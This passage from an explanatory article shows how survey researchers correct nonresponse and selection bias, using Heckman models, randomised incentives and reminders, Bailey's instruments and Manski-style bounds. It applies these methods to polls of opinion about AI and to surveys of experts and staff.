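
where σ is the standard deviation of opinion. The last term, λ, depends only on the response rate. It is the height of the normal curve at the cut-off between responding and not responding, divided by the response rate. At a response rate of 10% it is 1.755, at 20% it is 1.400, and at 100% it is zero.

With two response rates, the pollster can solve for μ. Suppose a company asks scientists to rate AI's usefulness from 0 to 10. It offers nothing to a random half, and 10% respond with an average rating of 6.2. It offers $50 to the other half, and 20% respond with an average of 5.9. Then 6.2 = μ + 1.755cσ and 5.9 = μ + 1.400cσ. Subtracting gives cσ = 0.845, so μ is 4.7. The paid group's lower average suggests that scientists who are reluctant to respond are less impressed by AI, and the estimate relies on this trend continuing among the 80% who didn't respond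 even for $50.

An extrapolation this long is sensitive to small errors. If the gap between the two averages had been 0.2 instead of 0.3, the corrected figure would have been 5.2. With 400 respondents in each group and a standard deviation of 2, each average has a margin of error of 0.2, but the corrected figure has a margin of error of about 1.2.

The method also needs an *instrument*, a variable z that changes who responds without changing anyone's opinion. Random assignment ensures that the paid and unpaid groups start out with the same opinions, but payment could still make people answer more favorably. Without an instrument, the correction depends heavily on the assumed shape of the normal curve. Lafférs (2026), in *Correcting for Nonignorable Nonresponse Bias in Ordinal Observational Survey Data*, uses no separate instrument in the main analysis and estimates correlations between roughly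 zero and 0.5. The method recovered the true population shares well in simulations, but simulations can't show whether real nonrespondents behave as the model assumes.

### A test against Norwegian records

In *Selection in Surveys*, Dutz, Huitfeldt and colleagues (2021) checked corrections for selection bias against official records of the jobs and earnings of everyone invited to a survey. Norway's statistics agency invited a random sample of 10,000 adults in April 2020 and asked about work during the Covid-19 lockdown. It randomly varied their chance of winning a prepaid card worth $110. Of those invited online, 45.7% took part with no chance of winning, 47.5% with a low chance and 51.6% with a high one.

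| Estimate of the share employed before the lockdown | Result |
|---|---|
| Official records | 57% |
| Respondents offered no incentive | 63% |
| Respondents offered a high incentive | 68% |
| Selection model that assumes a straight-line trend | 77% |
| Heckman's model | 83% |

The higher incentive raised the response rate but made the bias worse. Weighting by age, sex, schooling and immigration status didn't solve the problem. In the high-incentive group, it increased the overestimate of the share who lost their jobs from 2.1 to 4.6 percentage points. Heckman's model did worst, with an error about four times that of the uncorrected answers from people offered no incentive.

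Dutz and colleagues think the models failed because there were two kinds of nonrespondents. Some saw the invitation and declined, and these tended to be busy people with good jobs, whom a larger incentive could attract. Others never saw it. People who responded only after the last main reminder were less likely to have been employed than earlier respondents (55% versus 65%). Because incentives brought in more people with jobs, Heckman's model treated all the remaining nonrespondents as even more extreme cases of the same kind.

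The researchers then built a model that treats the two kinds separately. Its ranges contained the true value for five of six outcomes, but only after the researchers assumed that 40% of people never saw an invitation, a figure they chose with advice from the agency's survey staff. When they added a stronger assumption to narrow the ranges, the model's range for average monthly earnings before the lockdown was $4,171 to $4,376. The true figure was $3,096, and the uncorrected average among people offered no incentive was $3,666, so on this outcome the new model was also less accurate than no correction.

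Reminders can serve as an instrument too. *Correcting Nonresponse Bias Using Panel Data on Data Requests and Responses* (Harris, Eckhardt and Goldfarb, 2024) compares people who respond to the first request with those who respond only to later ones. In a test on artificial data built to resemble the Norwegian survey, the method's 95% ranges covered the true value for five of six variables. The method assumes that a person would give the same answer whenever they responded. That is reasonable for last month's earnings but less so for opinions about AI, which might change if a company releases a new model between the first email and the third.

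### Randomising the invitation in a political poll

The political scientist Michael Bailey has adapted randomised instruments to polling. His method assumes that opinion has the same effect on willingness to respond under two versions of an invitation. Suppose 60% respond to the standard version, half of whom say yes, and 35% respond to a less attractive version, of whom 57% say yes. The assumption then holds only if the true share who would say yes is 40%. In that case, people who would say yes respond at a rate of 75% to the standard version and 50% to the other, while everyone else responds at 50% and 25%. The odds of responding are therefore three times as high for the first group under both versions.

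*Countering Non-Ignorable Nonresponse in Survey Models with Randomized Response Instruments* (Bailey, 2025) corrects for nonresponse in a 2019 survey of 3,573 members of an Ipsos probability panel. Half were assigned to get political questions as usual, and 61% of them answered. The other half could choose to discuss politics, sports, movies or health, and the 22% who chose politics and answered counted as respondents. Across both halves, 77% of respondents said they were absolutely certain to vote. Ordinary weighting lowered this to 75%, and Bailey's method lowered it to about 57%, which is closer to typical turnout in midterm elections. The correction barely changed Donald Trump's overall approval rating, but it raised his approval among white Midwesterners from 43% to 58%.

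However, people who are certain to vote are probably keener than others to discuss politics. The choice of topics may therefore have created some of the selection that the method attributed to the whole survey. Suppose half of a population would say yes, and everyone has a 60% chance of responding to the standard version, so its estimate of 50% is unbiased. If the choice of topics reduces response to 30% among people who would say yes and 15% among the rest, the method will wrongly adjust that estimate to 36%. Bailey warns that an instrument of this kind can make an estimate worse than ordinary weighting would.

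A survey about AI that let people choose between AI and sports would run the same risk. Payment seems safer, but it may also violate an assumption of Bailey's method, which needs the link between opinion and responding to stay the same. In the bird-watching experiment, paying people two dollars weakened the link between interest in birds and responding.

### Ranges that don't depend on a model

A pollster can also say how far the truth could be from the result if nothing is known about nonrespondents. If a share r of the people invited respond, and a share m of them say yes, the lowest possible figure assumes that every nonrespondent would say no and the highest that every one would say yes:

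lowest = r × m

highest = r × m + (1 − r)

If 15% of people respond and 40% of them say yes, the true share is between 6% and 91%. The range would be similar for the share of researchers in AI Impacts' 2023 survey who gave an extremely bad outcome at least a 10% chance. Inviting more people wouldn't narrow the range, because its width is the share who don't respond. In the Norwegian study, the equivalent range for employment was 30% to 83%, which was too wide to be much use but, unlike Heckman's estimate, wasn't misleading.

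To narrow the range, the pollster has to state a limit on how much nonrespondents could differ from respondents. The table shows the range under several limits when 15% of the sample responds and 40% of respondents say yes.

| What the pollster is willing to assume | Possible true share |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 6% to 91% |
| Neither side is more than 3 times as likely to respond as the other | 18% to 67% |
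| Neither side is more than twice as likely | 25% to 57% |
| Neither side is more than 1.5 times as likely | 31% to 50% |
| Nonrespondents' share is within 10 points of respondents' | 31.5% to 48.5% |

The pollster can also calculate how nonrespondents would have to answer to overturn a conclusion. For "fewer than half say yes" to be wrong, at least 52% of nonrespondents would have to say yes, compared with 40% of respondents. Readers can then judge whether that is likely.

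Dominitz and Manski (2024), in *Using Total Margin of Error to Account for Non-Sampling Error*, applied this approach to a *New York Times*/Siena poll from summer 2024. About 1.4% of the voters called took part. Of those who chose between Donald Trump and Joe Biden, 54.4% chose Trump, and the usual margin of error was 2.5 points. Assuming nothing about nonrespondents, Dominitz and Manski put Trump's share at 50.1%, give or take 49.3 points. If Biden's support was 0 to 10 points higher among nonrespondents, the estimate becomes 49.5%, give or take 5.1 points, which is far more precise but no longer puts Trump ahead.

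Weighting alone does not narrow the range, because nonrespondents in every group could still hold any view. Dominitz and Manski therefore call it useless when nothing is known about nonrespondents. But election pollsters know from past results how far their weighted polls tend to miss, and the misses are far smaller than 49 points. An AI survey has no such record, so the limits its sponsor chooses are harder to defend. A sponsor could choose narrow limits to protect a result it likes, but readers would see the assumption and could replace it with their own.

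### Correcting for results that sponsors withhold

All of these methods correct for people missing from a survey. Medical researchers also correct for unpublished studies, using *selection models* that estimate how much more likely a favourable result is to be published than an unfavourable one.

Suppose a sponsor runs 20 similar polls, each with a standard error of 3 points, and the true figure is 50%. About ten polls come out above 50%, averaging 52.4%, and the sponsor publishes them all. The other ten average 47.6%, and the sponsor publishes two of them. The 12 published polls average 51.6%. If an analyst knew that the sponsor had published only a fifth of the unfavourable polls, the analyst could count each of those two five times, and the average would return to 50%.

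The analyst has to estimate that fifth from the published results. Chance alone should spread results roughly symmetrically around the truth, so a shortage on one side suggests that some are missing. In medicine, the shortage often begins at a known point, where results stop being statistically significant, and there may be dozens of trials of similar drugs. With only two unfavourable polls, the estimate would be little better than a guess.

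AI surveys are even less suited to selection models. Few use the same question with the same population, so a lopsided set of results could come from differences in wording or respondents. No obvious threshold separates a result a developer likes from one it doesn't. A selection model also can't recover the answers to a question that no published survey included.

### What is feasible for each kind of survey

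Weighting remains the main way to correct public polls, ideally by past vote, AI use and general attitude to AI as well as demographics. Randomised payments can help correct for who accepts an invitation, but not for who joined an opt-in panel, which may be the larger source of bias. A sponsor should therefore also publish a range like those above and state the assumption behind it.

A developer can correct selection bias better when it surveys its own users, because it can weight respondents to match all invited users on how often they use the product and what they use it for. These usage records may partly serve the purpose that past vote serves in election polls. The developer can also record who actually saw the invitation, which the Norwegian researchers had to guess. Any randomised incentive should appeal equally to fans and critics. A free month of Claude would be a poor choice for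 Anthropic because it is worth most to people who like Claude. Even perfectly corrected results would describe only the people on the invitation list.

Surveys of outside experts are well suited to randomised payments and reminders because the organiser has a list of names and writes to each person. In *Productivity Beliefs and Efficiency in Science* (2025), researchers surveyed US academics and randomly offered some of them a lottery for a gift card, a vote on which charities would receive a donation, or both, so that the researchers could use Heckman's correction. The Becker Friedman Institute points out in its summary of the Norwegian study that randomising needn't cost more, because an organiser can redistribute money it would have spent on incentives anyway.

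Low response rates make selection bias hard to correct. *Money, Time, and Grant Design* (2023) reports that, in another survey of academics, the response rate rose from 1.9% with no incentive or reminder to about 4.5% with both incentives and two reminders. At those rates, Heckman's formula magnifies any error in the gap between the two groups' averages about seven times. AI Impacts' 2023 pilot had the right design, but its paid and unpaid groups had only about 900 people each, and Grace and colleagues later offered the unpaid group the reward too. Even if 15% of each group had responded before then, the margin of error on a difference between them would have been about 12 percentage points.

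A company surveying its own staff may not need a statistical model, because it has a complete list of employees and can give them paid time to answer. If 90% of all staff respond and 60% of them say yes, the true share is between 54% and 64%, whatever the others would have said. A random sample of 200 would also work if the company followed up with everyone in it, although this would add a margin of error of about 7 points. In either case, an outside body should collect the answers, keep names from the employer and publish only totals, so that employees have less reason to stay silent or to flatter the company.
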